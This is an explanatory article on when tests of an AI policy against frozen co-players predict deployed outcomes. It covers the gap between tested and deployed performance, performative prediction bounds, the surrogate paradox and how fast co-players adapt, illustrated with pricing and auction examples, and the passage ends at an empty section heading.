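# When tests against fixed co-players still predict deployed outcomes: adaptation speed, policy footprint and stable equilibria

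## What a test against fixed co-players measures

Many AI systems get results that depend partly on what others do. A shopping agent buys from sellers who set their own prices, a trading program faces other traders, and a self-driving car shares the road with other drivers. Each system follows a policy, a rule that determines its action in every situation it meets. Its co-players are the other people, firms or AI systems whose behaviour affects the outcome. Before release, evaluators often score a new policy in a frozen test, where the co-players' policies stay fixed. After release, the co-players can change their policies, and they may have good reason to.

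A test against frozen co-players can therefore mislead even when the evaluator runs it without error. But it can also be roughly right, and it needs far fewer resources than the alternatives. Whether to rely on it depends on how fast the co-players adapt, how much the new policy disturbs them, and where their adaptation would end.

### A shopping agent and two sellers

Ning (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, illustrates the problem with a small artificial market in which two sellers offer a subscription. Each seller picks a monthly markup of 0, 4 or 8 units and one of three ways of stating its fees, from plain to convoluted, which makes 81 possible pairs of offers. A language model buys on the consumer's behalf or declines both offers. Ning compared a buyer that had a calculator with one that received a verified total price for each offer.

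One score is how often the buyer picks the best offer available. This is a proxy objective, a measured substitute for the true objective, which here is consumer surplus, or the value of the service minus the payment and a small charge for computing. On a fixed menu that gave all 81 pairs equal weight, the calculator version chose an optimal offer 84.00 percent of the time, compared with 68.57 percent for the version with verified totals. The calculator version also produced more consumer surplus, so an evaluator who measured the true objective on that menu instead of the proxy would still have picked it.

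Sellers, however, choose their offers to make money. A seller's best response is the markup and wording that earn it the most, given how the buyer chooses and what the rival offers. An equilibrium is a combination of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Ning calculated the correlated equilibria for each buyer, in which a shared signal may coordinate the sellers, and looked at the one worst for consumers. In those equilibria the order reversed, with a surplus of 53.06 for verified totals and 32.92 for the calculator. A likely reason is that the profit from a buyer's mistake depends on the price at which it happens, so a buyer that errs rarely but at high markups can give sellers a reason to charge them.

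The reversal is uncertain. Sellers did not adjust their menus in the experiment, and the equilibria were calculated from the buyer's recorded choices. When Ning resampled the scenarios and solved the market again, the advantage of verified totals ranged from −13.32 to 33.77. The study is good evidence that a ranking on a fixed menu can fail to hold for the menu sellers would choose, but only weak evidence about which buyer a real market would favour.

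### Why evaluators freeze co-players

Most methods for training and testing a single agent assume a stationary environment, in which the same action in the same situation always has the same distribution of results. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) describes how this assumption fails when several agents learn at once. Each agent's environment changes as the others learn, so its best response changes too. Some basic algorithms ignore this and treat the other agents as part of a stationary environment. Keeping the co-players fixed makes that assumption true for as long as the test lasts.

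Fixed co-players also make it easier to attribute a difference in score to the policy being tested. *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tests revisions to the written strategies of language-model agents by running the old and new versions against the same stored opponents, with the same random draws. If X and Y are the two payoffs, the variance of their difference is Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2Cov(X, Y), so the luck that both runs share largely cancels. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) treats reactive traffic as essential for training a driving model but tests the model with recorded traffic. If the test used reactive traffic, the score would depend partly on the quality of the traffic simulation.

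According to Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, a reactive driving simulation takes hours per model and its results vary a good deal from run to run, while scoring against recordings is orders of magnitude faster and almost perfectly repeatable. Reactive simulations may also be unrealistic. In finance, a market of simulated traders responds to the strategy under test, which a replayed market does not substantially do, but it may not resemble a real market, according to Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019) in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*.

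Test results can depend on whether the evaluator freezes the co-players' policies or their actions. Replaying recorded actions is stricter, because a driver with a fixed policy still brakes when the car ahead slows down, while a recording of that driver does not. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *AETHER* by running four driving planners through 656 pairs of episodes, once among recorded cars and once among cars that kept to their recorded routes but braked for obstacles. Replay made the planners look worse than they were, because recorded cars ran into the back of planners that departed from the original drive. When the other cars could brake, episodes with collisions that were not the planner's fault fell from 195 to 9. Episodes with at-fault collisions went from 113 to 139, a change within the noise. The ranking of the four planners stayed the same, although planners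 next to each other in the ranking were too close to separate.

Other driving results are also fairly reassuring. Across eight planners, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between a score from replayed traffic and a score from a reactive simulator. The most visible exception was a planner that fell from third place to fifth, which they attributed to the simulator's penalties for slow driving. *NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced the replay-based score, reports that the score tracked longer simulations about equally well whether or not the simulated cars reacted. But the reactive cars in that comparison, like those in AETHER, respond within seconds according to fixed rules and never learn. These results support using replay for short manoeuvres, but they don't show whether human drivers would learn, over some months, to cut in front of a cautious self-driving car.

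### The gap between tested and deployed performance

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, give the problem a formal definition. Let J be the total reward that a policy π can expect to collect, with later rewards discounted. J_train is that total under the conditions on record before deployment, and J_deploy is the total under the conditions that the co-players' responses bring about. The gap is the difference:

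Gap(π) = J_train(π) − J_deploy(π)

For a frozen test, J_train is the test score. A positive gap means that the test overestimated the policy's deployed performance, and a negative gap means that it underestimated it, as with the rear-end collisions. The reward in the formula may itself be a proxy, in which case the deployed policy may keep its score while performance on the true objective falls.

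To see where the gap comes from, let θ be some adjustable feature of the policy, such as how hard it exploits a habit of its co-players. As θ increases, the chain rule of calculus splits the change in deployed performance into two parts:

dJ_deploy/dθ = ∂J_deploy/∂θ + Σⱼ (∂J_deploy/∂πⱼ) × (dπⱼ/dθ)

The first term is the direct effect, which is the change in performance when every co-player's policy πⱼ is held fixed. The sum is the indirect effect. For each co-player j, it multiplies the change in that co-player's best response by how sensitive performance is to that change. A test against fixed co-players measures only the direct effect and treats the sum as zero.

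Trivedi and colleagues call a family of policies self-undermining when the adjustment that most improves tested performance lowers deployed performance. They assume that co-players best-respond to the policy and that these responses vary smoothly with it. They also assume that the regularities the policy exploits last only while co-players don't change their behavior, so exploiting them more improves performance as long as nobody reacts. Finally, they assume that co-players' adaptations hurt the deployer. It follows that if co-players respond strongly enough, the loss from their adaptations exceeds the direct gain from the adjustment.

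Suppose that one more unit of θ directly adds 1 point to the score, and that each unit by which the co-players shift subtracts half a point. If they shift by one unit, the deployed gain is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the test result was twice as large as the real gain but had the correct sign. If they shift by three units, the deployed gain is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the change lowers the score even though the test showed an improvement.

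The result is thus narrower than its name suggests. It applies when co-players respond strongly. If they respond weakly, the same equation puts the total effect close to the direct one, so a test against fixed co-players works. The result concerns the direction of an improvement, so a large gap can exist without any self-undermining. The assumption that adaptation hurts the deployer also fails in many settings where the parties' interests overlap. For example, a driver who learns to leave more room for a robot helps the robot. Finally, the equation leaves out how long co-players take to respond. It describes them after they have finished, and a deployment may be over, or due for a new test, well before that.

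### Whether static evaluation can be enough

Trivedi and colleagues say that offline evaluation is insufficient among adaptive agents and that evaluators must include counterparties that adapt. But they also say that weakly capable systems may induce only small adaptations and the gap between test and deployment could stay within bounds, and they expect conventional methods to remain effective in narrow domains. They worry about more capable systems, which exploit regularities more deeply and so give other agents a stronger reason to change.

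Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, survey a neighbouring field, the study of predictions that influence what they predict. They make a similar split and arrive at something more permissive. A model's deployed risk (its expected loss once in use) equals its risk under current conditions plus whatever change in risk its own deployment causes. The first part is what a static evaluation measures, and the survey gives a bound on the rest. If φ is the model now in use and θ its replacement, then

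deployed risk of θ ≤ risk of θ under current conditions + L × ε × ‖θ − φ‖

Here L is how steeply the loss changes with the data, ε is how far the data move per unit of change in the model, and the last factor is the distance between the two models. As ε approaches zero the extra term disappears, and static evaluation is all that anyone needs. Their illustration is a traffic forecast. A service with millions of users changes the traffic it forecasts, and a service with a smaller share of drivers has a smaller effect. (Performative power, which *Performative Power* (2022) defines, is a measure of how far a firm can move its participants in this way.)

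The two positions differ less over the mathematics than over which case is typical. It seems a mistake, though, to judge influence by capability, as in the concession about weakly capable systems. A highly capable trading policy with a small account may leave the market unchanged, while a crude route planner on millions of phones can clog a side street. The policy's footprint matters more, meaning how much its full-scale use changes the conditions its co-players face.

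The bound assumes that the same model always brings about the same conditions, whatever came before, and that a single population responds to it. Trivedi and colleagues have in mind several strategic actors whose history matters. When several equilibria exist, a small change can determine which one the actors reach. Because ε has to cover every pair of models under consideration, a tipping point anywhere among them makes it very large. The bound is then too loose to be useful, and an evaluator who had estimated ε from a few mild changes would not know this.

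### How the conditions fit together

Over a limited period, the indirect effect is roughly the product of how far the co-players would eventually move, what share of that movement they complete in time, and how much each unit of movement changes the score. In the invented example, a shift of three units turned a gain of 1 into a loss of 0.5, which is an indirect loss of 1.5. If the co-players complete only a tenth of that shift before the horizon (the end of the period for which the prediction has to hold), the indirect loss is 0.15 and the policy keeps 0.85 of its gain. Slow adaptation reduces the share completed, while a small footprint reduces how far the co-players would eventually move. Either can be enough to keep the indirect effect small, provided the other quantities are not very large.

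*ConventionPlay* (2026) provides a small experimental example of slow adaptation. Its agents must coordinate with unfamiliar partners, and they first probe whether a partner will follow them to a more valuable convention. Where conventions differed in value, these agents beat the baselines by 10 to 50 percent with adaptive partners, but did up to 5 percent worse than the baselines with partners who adapted little or not at all. Results from fixed partners would therefore have predicted which agent did better with partners of low adaptivity, but not with adaptive ones.

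Lyu and Xu (2026), in *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent*, state a version of the condition as a theorem. A player practises a strategy against an opponent that learns from every game, and has to decide whether the strategy will still win the next game often enough. Past wins can overstate its chances, because an opponent that is about to repair its weakness produces the same record as one that never will. Let q be the target probability of winning, Δ the strategy's initial margin above it, λ the most that the margin can shrink per game, and α the tolerated chance of a wrong selection. Up to a constant factor, a reliable choice requires

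Δ/λ ≥ q(1 − q)/(αΔ²)

The left side is the number of games for which the margin is guaranteed to last, and the right side is the number needed to gather the evidence. Because the margin appears on both sides, halving it requires an opponent that learns eight times more slowly. The player must also stop practicing at a random moment hidden from the opponent. Otherwise, the opponent could delay the repair until just after the last practice game.

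A new policy with a small footprint causes little change in its co-players, but they may already be changing for other reasons. Zhang and colleagues warn that a strategy may look good against the latest opponents only because it exploits a temporary configuration. In their auction experiment, four bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. The agents start out bidding about 90 percent of what the item is worth to them, whereas in equilibrium they would bid 75 percent. Suppose a newcomer values the item at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 and bids 0.6, against three rivals whose valuations are spread evenly over the scale. If the rivals bid 90 percent, the newcomer wins about 30 percent of the time and expects a profit of 0.059. If they bid 75 percent, the newcomer wins 51 percent of the time and expects 0.102. A test against the starting bidders would therefore understate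 the eventual profit by about two-fifths, even if the newcomer had no influence on the other bidders.

An equilibrium is stable if the adapting agents return to it after a small disturbance. When there is only one, and adaptation leads there from any starting point, the evaluator knows where the co-players will end up and can work out the frozen score's error in advance. In the auction, the frozen score was still wrong, but it would have been 0.098, within 4 percent of the eventual figure, if the tested rivals had been bidding 76 percent. So a single stable equilibrium is a reason to trust a frozen test only if the tested co-players were already near the equilibrium that exists with the new policy in place. A policy with a large footprint may have moved that equilibrium from where it was before.

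The conditions are not independent. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present a theorem showing that, for loss functions of a suitable shape, repeated retraining converges to a unique stable point whenever ε is below a threshold. In that setting, with one model facing one population, a small enough footprint guarantees a single stable point, but the equilibrium can also be unique when the footprint is large, and it can then lie far from the tested state. An evaluator who can show that co-players will barely change before the horizon needs no argument about equilibria. Otherwise, the evaluator needs to show that the co-players had settled before the test if the footprint is small, or provide evidence about where they will settle afterwards if it is large.

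## Setting the tolerated error and the period it must hold for

Co-players nearly always change their behavior a little, so before measuring any change, an evaluator has to decide how much would matter. That depends on the decision the test result will inform. The evaluator should write down that decision, the period over which the prediction has to hold, and the largest error that would leave the decision unchanged.

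Consider an invented pricing problem. A firm and its only rival both charge 5 for similar products. The firm's monthly sales are

sales = 10 − 2p + r

where p is its own price and r is the rival's. Costs are zero, so profit is price times sales. At present the firm sells 5 units and earns 25. Its pricing agent, an AI system, proposes a price of 3.75, and a frozen test, in which the rival stays at 5, puts the new profit at 28.13. No other price would earn more against a rival that charges 5. But the rival may also cut its price, and the firm's profit then depends on how much of the cut the rival matches.

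| Situation | Rival's price | Sales | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old price | 5.00 | 5.00 | 25.00 |
| New price, rival frozen | 5.00 | 7.50 | 28.13 |
| New price, rival matches two thirds of the cut | 4.17 | 6.67 | 25.00 |
| New price, rival matches the whole cut | 3.75 | 6.25 | 23.44 |

If the firm only has to decide whether to adopt the new price, it can tolerate an error of up to 3.13, the predicted gain. Other sources of error count toward this limit, so if chance alone could have made the test result 1 too high, only 2.13 is left for the rival's reaction. The tolerance also depends on the decision. A firm that puts 28.13 into its budget and can absorb a shortfall of 1 can tolerate an error of only 1, even if the price cut would still be worthwhile with a larger error.

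Choosing between two new policies can be more demanding, because both scores may be wrong. If policy A's score could be 2 too high and policy B's could be 1 too low, A must lead by more than 3 in the test for the evaluator to be sure it is better. A smaller lead is enough if co-players would respond to both policies in much the same way, since the errors then partly cancel.

The horizon usually runs until the deployer can next change the policy. If a firm reviews its price every month, the horizon is a month, unless it has signed year-long contracts at the new price. The horizon is then a year, regardless of how often the firm reviews the figures.

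### A bound on the error

Let J(π, c) be the expected score of policy π when the co-players behave in manner c. The test measures the score at c₀, the behaviour of the frozen co-players, but the deployed policy will meet behaviour c₁. Suppose that each unit of change in the co-players' behaviour changes the score by at most L. Then

|J(π, c₁) − J(π, c₀)| ≤ L × distance between c₀ and c₁

The error is at most the sensitivity of the score, L, multiplied by the distance the co-players move. At a price of 3.75, each unit change in the rival's price changes the firm's sales by 1 and its profit by 3.75, so L is 3.75. A rival that matches the whole cut moves by 1.25, which gives a maximum error of 4.69. This equals the actual error, 28.13 minus 23.44, because profit here is a straight-line function of the rival's price. The bound will be loose in most applications because it applies the steepest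 effect anywhere to all the movement and assumes that no effects cancel. It also limits only the size of the error, not its direction. If the rival raised its price, the frozen test would be too pessimistic.

An evaluator can estimate L without waiting for anyone to adapt, by repeating the frozen test with the rival's price set by hand to 4.5, 4 and 3.5 and measuring how much the profit changes. L has to be measured on the policy under test, because policies differ in how much their profit depends on the rival's price. At the old price of 5, each one-unit change in the rival's price changed profit by 5.

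The distance is harder to estimate, and treating full matching as the worst case may set it too low. If the rival faces the same kind of demand and also has no costs, its best response to 3.75 is to charge 3.44. The firm's profit would then fall to 22.27, and the error would be 5.86, compared with 4.69 under full matching.

Some of the distance may also exist at launch, before anyone has adapted, because the tested co-players were not the ones the policy will meet. *IB-RL* (2026), a paper on training negotiating agents, calls this a static-counterpart mismatch and measures it as the drop in reward when an agent trained against one frozen counterpart meets others. The reward drops when the agent earned it mainly in exchanges that other counterparts would be unlikely to produce. The total distance is at most the initial mismatch plus the later adaptation, so an evaluator who allows only for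 adaptation can exceed the tolerance at launch.

### The sensitivity constant

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which founded the field that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner survey, turned this reasoning into a bound that depends on how much the deployer changes its model. In the paper, D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ, and the earth mover's distance measures how far apart two such distributions are. If each distribution is a pile of earth, this distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth times how far it travels. For example, if 30 percent of sellers cut their prices by 1 and the others do nothing, the distribution of prices has moved by 0.3.

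The map from models to distributions is ε-sensitive if, for every pair of models θ and θ′,

earth mover's distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) ≤ ε × ‖θ − θ′‖

To get from data to loss, suppose that moving one data point by one unit changes its loss by at most L. The earth mover's distance is the average distance the data travels when the old distribution is reshaped into the new one with as little total movement as possible. The loss on each bit of data changes by at most L times the distance it travels, so the average loss changes by at most L times the earth mover's distance. Together, the two steps limit the change in expected loss to L × ε × ‖θ − θ′‖, the extra term in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's bound.

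In the pricing problem, the only parameter is the firm's price. A rival that matches every change in full has an ε of 1, and one that matches two thirds of each change has an ε of 2/3. The first gives 3.75 × 1 × 1.25, or 4.69 again.

Perdomo and colleagues worked out ε for a simulation based on the records of 18,357 borrowers. The simulated applicants could alter three of their ten recorded features, such as how much of their available credit they used, to look safer to the bank's model. Each applicant's best response to a model θ was to shift those features by −εθ. When the bank replaces θ with θ′, each applicant ends up at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ from where they would have been, so the distribution as a whole also moves by at most that distance. The calculation is exact only because the researchers chose how applicants respond. A bank would have to estimate ε for real borrowers from data.

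For some co-players no finite ε exists. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that the data often jump when people act only if a prediction crosses a threshold. Perdomo and colleagues give an extreme case in which a model predicts a single number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise. Suppose the current prediction is 0, so the outcome is always 1. In a frozen test, a new model predicting 1 would have no error, but once that model is in use the outcome becomes 0 and its error is always the largest possible.

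A rival that ignores small price cuts but matches any cut of more than 1 behaves similarly. Cuts of 0.99 and 1.01 are almost the same policy, yet they lead to very different prices. The original bound still works, because a rival that does no more than match moves by at most 1.25. When co-players respond to thresholds, limiting the distance itself is therefore better than relying on ε.

Records from earlier policies can tighten the bound. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe how to calculate a separate bound from the data produced under each previously deployed model and keep the lowest. The lowest usually comes from a past policy close to the new one. Suppose the firm once charged 4 and the rival also settled at 4. Testing the new price against the rival's behaviour from that time gives a profit of 24.38. Because the new price is only 0.25 away from 4, the error is at most 0.94 if the rival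 matches fully. Testing against today's rival gives 28.13, with an error of up to 4.69. The estimate from the older records is much closer to the eventual profit and correctly indicates that the cut would lose money, but 24.38 plus 0.94 is slightly above the current profit of 25, so the bound alone does not rule out a gain.

### When the proxy and the true objective separate

So far the test has measured profit, which is what the firm wants, but many tests measure a more convenient proxy. If the firm had tracked sales instead, it would have seen them rise from 5 to 7.5 in the frozen test and stand at 6.25 after the rival matched the cut. Sales would still have been up 25 percent when profit had fallen by 6 percent.

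Suppose a new policy improves the proxy by a and the true objective by b in the frozen test, and the co-players' reaction then reduces these gains by u and v. Each point gained on the proxy came with b/a points on the true objective in the test, and comes with (b − v)/(a − u) after the reaction. These ratios are equal only if u/a = v/b, that is, if the reaction removes the same share of both gains. Here the reaction removed half of the gain in sales (1.25 of 2.5) but one and a half times the gain in profit (4.69 against 3.13). Each extra unit of sales therefore came with 1.25 of extra profit in the test, but with 1.25 of lost profit after the reaction.

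Profit falls below its old level once the rival matches two thirds of the firm's price cut, but sales would fall below theirs only once the rival cut its price by twice as much as the firm had. Between those points, sales are higher but profit is lower, so the proxy gives the wrong answer, and more sales data would not reveal the error.

Statisticians call this pattern the surrogate paradox, after the surrogate measures that clinical trials use when the outcome takes too long to observe. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) defines one form of it as a case where a treatment improves the surrogate and the surrogate improves the outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. The price cut fits this definition, since it raises sales and more sales at a given price raise profit. The paper also notes that a strong correlation with the outcome is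 not enough to make a good surrogate. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists several sets of conditions that rule the paradox out, including some that researchers can test on observed data. But data from a frozen test contain no reaction by the co-players, so passing such a check on those data provides little evidence about what happens after the co-players adapt.

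The surrogate index, a method by Athey and colleagues for predicting long-term effects from short-term measurements, relies on two assumptions that help to locate the fault. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) states them formally. Surrogacy means that the treatment carries no further information about the outcome once the surrogate and the background characteristics are known. Comparability means that the surrogate has the same relationship to the outcome in the new setting as in the data used to establish that relationship.

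The pricing example violates the surrogacy assumption because the price cut affects profit directly, not only through sales. Each sale brings in 3.75 instead of 5. This was also true in the frozen test, but sales rose enough to hide it. At the new price, the firm needs 6.67 sales to break even. It had 7.5 in the test but only 6.25 after the rival reacted. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) describes such effects as common in practice and says that nobody can check the assumption directly if the treatment and the long-term outcome never appear together in the data.

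Adapting co-players can break comparability too. Suppose a shop rates its sellers by customer reviews, which used to reflect quality, and the sellers learn to offer refunds in exchange for good reviews. Reviews then improve while quality stays the same. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects lessons from industry practitioners, describes a version in which the company itself games the measure. Engagement after 7 days may have predicted engagement after 60 days in past experiments, but it is unlikely to keep doing so if a team raises it by sending users a notification every seventh day. The practitioners generally agreed that such proxies perform well only among experiments of the same class. By that standard, a proxy validated on changes that co-players didn't respond to is poorly supported for a change that they do respond to.

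A proxy for demand can also move in the right direction while the profit estimate has the wrong sign. *Price Experimentation and Interference* (Johari, Page and Weintraub, 2023) analyses experiments in which a platform changes the price of some listings and leaves the others alone. Customers switch to whichever group is cheaper, so the experiment overstates how strongly demand responds to price, though it still gets the direction right. The error in the profit effect is the error in the demand effect times the margin per sale, and it can be large enough to reverse the sign. A price cut may then look profitable in the experiment when cutting every price would cause a loss. The paper applies its model to published estimates for Airbnb in large American cities and finds that every market is susceptible to this reversal.

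No rival adapts in that model. The error arises because the two groups of listings compete with each other during the experiment. The arithmetic is still close to that of the frozen test, with the unchanged listings in place of the frozen rival. The cheaper listings take customers from the unchanged ones during the experiment, but that gain disappears once every listing has the lower price.

If the evaluator can measure the true objective, the simplest precaution is to score both measures in the repeated frozen tests that estimate L. With the rival's price set by hand to 4, the firm's sales would be 6.5, still well above 5, but its profit would be 24.38, already below 25. If the true objective takes too long to observe, the evaluator needs past cases in which co-players reacted to a similar change and someone later recorded the outcome.

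### Adding time

The bounds so far describe co-players that have finished adapting. To track co-players while they are still adapting, an evaluator needs a model with memory. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that the basic version of performative prediction lacks this memory.

*Decision-Dependent Risk Minimization in Geometrically Decaying Dynamic Environments* (Ray, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple model of gradual adaptation. In each period, a share λ of the old behaviour remains and the response to the current policy replaces the rest, so λⁿ of the old behaviour is left after n periods. One interpretation is that a fraction 1 − λ of the population learns about the new policy in each period. The paper's main example is street parking in San Francisco, where drivers may take a while to notice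 a new price or change their routines. After n periods, the earth mover's distance from the starting point is 1 − λⁿ times the full distance, and the error bound is scaled down by the same factor.

In continuous time, the share of the shift still to come after time t is exp(−kt), where k is the adaptation rate. Its inverse, 1/k, is the time constant, the time in which the co-players complete about 63 percent of their shift. If the rival eventually matches the whole cut, its price at time t is 3.75 + 1.25 × exp(−kt), and the firm's profit at that moment is 23.44 + 4.69 × exp(−kt). Averaging this over a horizon T gives

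mean profit = 23.44 + 4.69 × (1 − exp(−kT))/(kT)

Only the product kT matters, which is the horizon measured in time constants. The table converts kT into months for a rival with a time constant of three months.

| kT | Horizon | Mean profit | Frozen test too high by | Profit at the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 days | 27.90 | 0.23 | 27.68 |
| 1 | 3 months | 26.40 | 1.72 | 25.16 |
| 2.8 | 8.5 months | 25.00 | 3.1 | 23.7 |
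| 10 | 30 months | 23.91 | 4.22 | 23.44 |

For short horizons, the error is roughly 4.69 × kT/2, because the rival has been moving for half the period on average. Mean profit falls to the old level of 25 at about kT = 2.8, and over any longer horizon the frozen test leads to the wrong decision.

Each tolerance from the start of the section sets a maximum horizon. With a time constant of three months, the firm that only has to choose a price can rely on the test for about eight and a half months. If it reserves 1 for chance variation, the limit falls to kT = 1.4, or about four months. The firm with the strict budget can tolerate an error of 1 in its mean profit, and the error reaches that level at kT = 0.5, or six weeks. A firm that could tolerate an error of more than 4.69 would not need to know the rival's speed, provided the rival did no more than match.

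It also matters whether the deployer cares about average profit or about the state it ends up in. The firm's current profit drops below 25 when kt reaches 1.1, a little over three months after the cut. The average stays above 25 for another five months only because it includes the early gains. If the firm could return to the old price and expect the rival to follow, it would do best to switch back when current profit falls to 25. If the rival would stay at the lower price, the early gains must be weighed against a loss that may continue long after the horizon, and the average omits any loss after that date.

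Some co-players will not follow the assumed exponential curve. A rival that reviews its prices once a quarter may do nothing for three months and then match the cut at once. The frozen test's prediction would be exact until that day and off by 4.69 afterwards. With a delay of d before full matching, the firm's average profit returns to 25 at a horizon of 3d, which is nine months here. That is close to the figure for gradual matching, but the firm would see no warning in its first-quarter profits.

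Groups may also adapt at different speeds. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) studies populations in which some people get the information and resources to respond sooner than others. Suppose the firm faces many rivals and r is their average price. Half of them use repricing software, with kT = 10, and the other half are slow, with kT = 0.1. The error is the average of 4.22 and 0.23, or 2.22, and the price cut is still worthwhile over the horizon. An evaluator who averaged the rates first and used kT = 5.05 would get an error of 3.77 and reject the price cut. The formula therefore needs a separate rate for each group, which the evaluator has to estimate from how that group has responded to earlier changes.

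## Measuring how fast co-players adapt

In the pricing problem, we assumed that the rival had a time constant of three months. An evaluator has to estimate the time constant for real co-players, and one co-player may need several. For example, an AI seller might change its offer within a conversation, rewrite its own instructions overnight and switch to a new underlying model twice a year.

### Channels of adaptation

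Co-players adapt fastest by learning within a single conversation or episode. A language model's reply depends on everything earlier in the exchange, so its behaviour can change within seconds without any change to its weights, the numbers set in training. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) applies this to bargaining agents, which adapt to an opponent over repeated negotiations without retraining.

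Agents can also edit the text and code around the model. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the harness. It includes the system prompt, stored memories, skill files (written instructions for particular kinds of task) and the program that runs the agent. Edits require few resources and take effect at once. In one experiment, which left the model's weights unchanged, an agent worked through 50 tasks in which it had to ask users for missing information. A method that rewrites the prompt raised its accuracy on such tasks by 15.5 points, from 53.8 percent. The agent then did 50 tasks in which users supplied all the information and needless questions counted against it, and it lost 13 of the points it had gained on the first kind of task.

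Retraining is a slower way to adapt. Chen and colleagues describe retraining a language model after every session as prohibitively expensive, and fine-tuning on a few recent interactions tends to damage its general abilities. The weights therefore usually change when a new version of the model is released, and every agent that uses the model may change on the same day.

People and institutions often take weeks or months to adapt. *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate* (Hall, Horton and Knoepfle, 2023) studied Uber's fare changes in 36 American cities between 2014 and 2017. After a fare increase, drivers at first earned more per hour. They then worked longer hours while passengers travelled less, so drivers spent less of each hour carrying passengers. Hourly earnings returned to near their old level in about two months.

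A firm that uses software can adapt at two speeds. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, point out that a retailer's pricing program may react to rivals automatically, but the retailer updates the program less often than the program updates prices. A test that runs a fixed copy of the program would include its automatic reactions but miss the retailer's later updates to it.

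A co-player that could adapt quickly may not do so. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026), groups played ten successive games in which they had to coordinate with unseen partners using only shared feedback. Human groups improved, while language-model groups mostly stayed at the same level and sometimes got worse. Speeds reported in other studies are also not a safe substitute for measurement. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) reports that models needed 3.7 rounds to recover from an opponent's change of strategy and people needed 5.4, but only ten people took part, and the paper's introduction says that people recovered faster.

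### Fixed weights do not make a fixed co-player

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) shows how much adaptation can continue after training stops. The agents played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect in every round. Each player scores 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 2 and the other player scores −1.

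The agents were small neural networks that received the whole history of the current game. In training, each played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a randomly chosen fixed strategy. A fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Nobody told the agents which kind of opponent they faced, so they had to work it out from the opponent's moves.

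Agents from this mixed pool learned to cooperate with one another. Weis and colleagues then changed the training in two separate experiments. In one, they told the agents at the start of each game which opponent they faced. In the other, they removed the fixed strategies from the pool. The agents ended in mutual defection both times. Weis and colleagues conclude that cooperation depended on the agents learning to infer an opponent's strategy during play.

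They also trained an agent against only fixed strategies, and it learned to find the best response to its opponent within a single game. They then froze its weights and trained a new agent against it. The frozen agent still adapted within each game, and the new agent learned to extort it, steering it into cooperating on unequal terms. With one of the two training methods, the new agent earned about 1.25 per round, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation.

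Strictly, the frozen agent's policy was fixed, because the same history always led to the same probabilities of cooperating. A test against a frozen co-player can therefore include learning within an episode, if the test episodes are as long as the deployed ones and start from a similar history. If the test clears the co-player's memory every ten rounds and the deployed system keeps it for 100, the score reflects play against a co-player that has barely begun to learn. The test also leaves out changes in how the co-player learns. When two extorting agents trained against each other, both moved towards cooperation, although with one training method some runs later returned to defection. The study used small networks in a game with two moves, so it is better evidence that agents with frozen weights can adapt than of how fast commercial agents adapt.

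### Agents that revise their written strategies

Zhang and colleagues' bidding agents adapt by editing their harness. Each of the four agents has up to five written skills, such as a bidding rule, and a memory of recent results. After each generation of 20 auctions, a language model proposes four revisions of each agent's skills.

Before an agent adopts a revision, the revision must pass a paired test of 64 auctions against frozen copies of opponents from the last eight generations, with their old skills and a neutral memory. It must raise the average payoff by at least 0.005. If several revisions qualify, the system also considers how much each differs from the other agents' skills. All four agents switch to their new skills at the same time, so a revision that passed against frozen opponents may then face opponents that have also changed.

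Zhang and colleagues compared this method with one that revises skills directly from recent results, without a test. After 15 generations, the agents that tested their revisions were on average 0.057 from the equilibrium bids, compared with 0.133 for the others, which had drifted away from equilibrium. In a second game, where firms choose how much to produce, both methods brought the agents closer to equilibrium, to distances of 0.065 and 0.077.

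In the auction, the four agents that tested their revisions adopted a combined 0.78 edits per generation, while the others adopted 3.98. That is about one edit per agent every 100 auctions instead of every 20. Both groups used the same language model with the same frozen weights, so knowing a co-player's model is not enough to know how fast it adapts. The experiment does not show that fewer edits brought the agents closer to equilibrium, because Zhang and colleagues did not run their method without the acceptance rule.

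### Estimating a time constant

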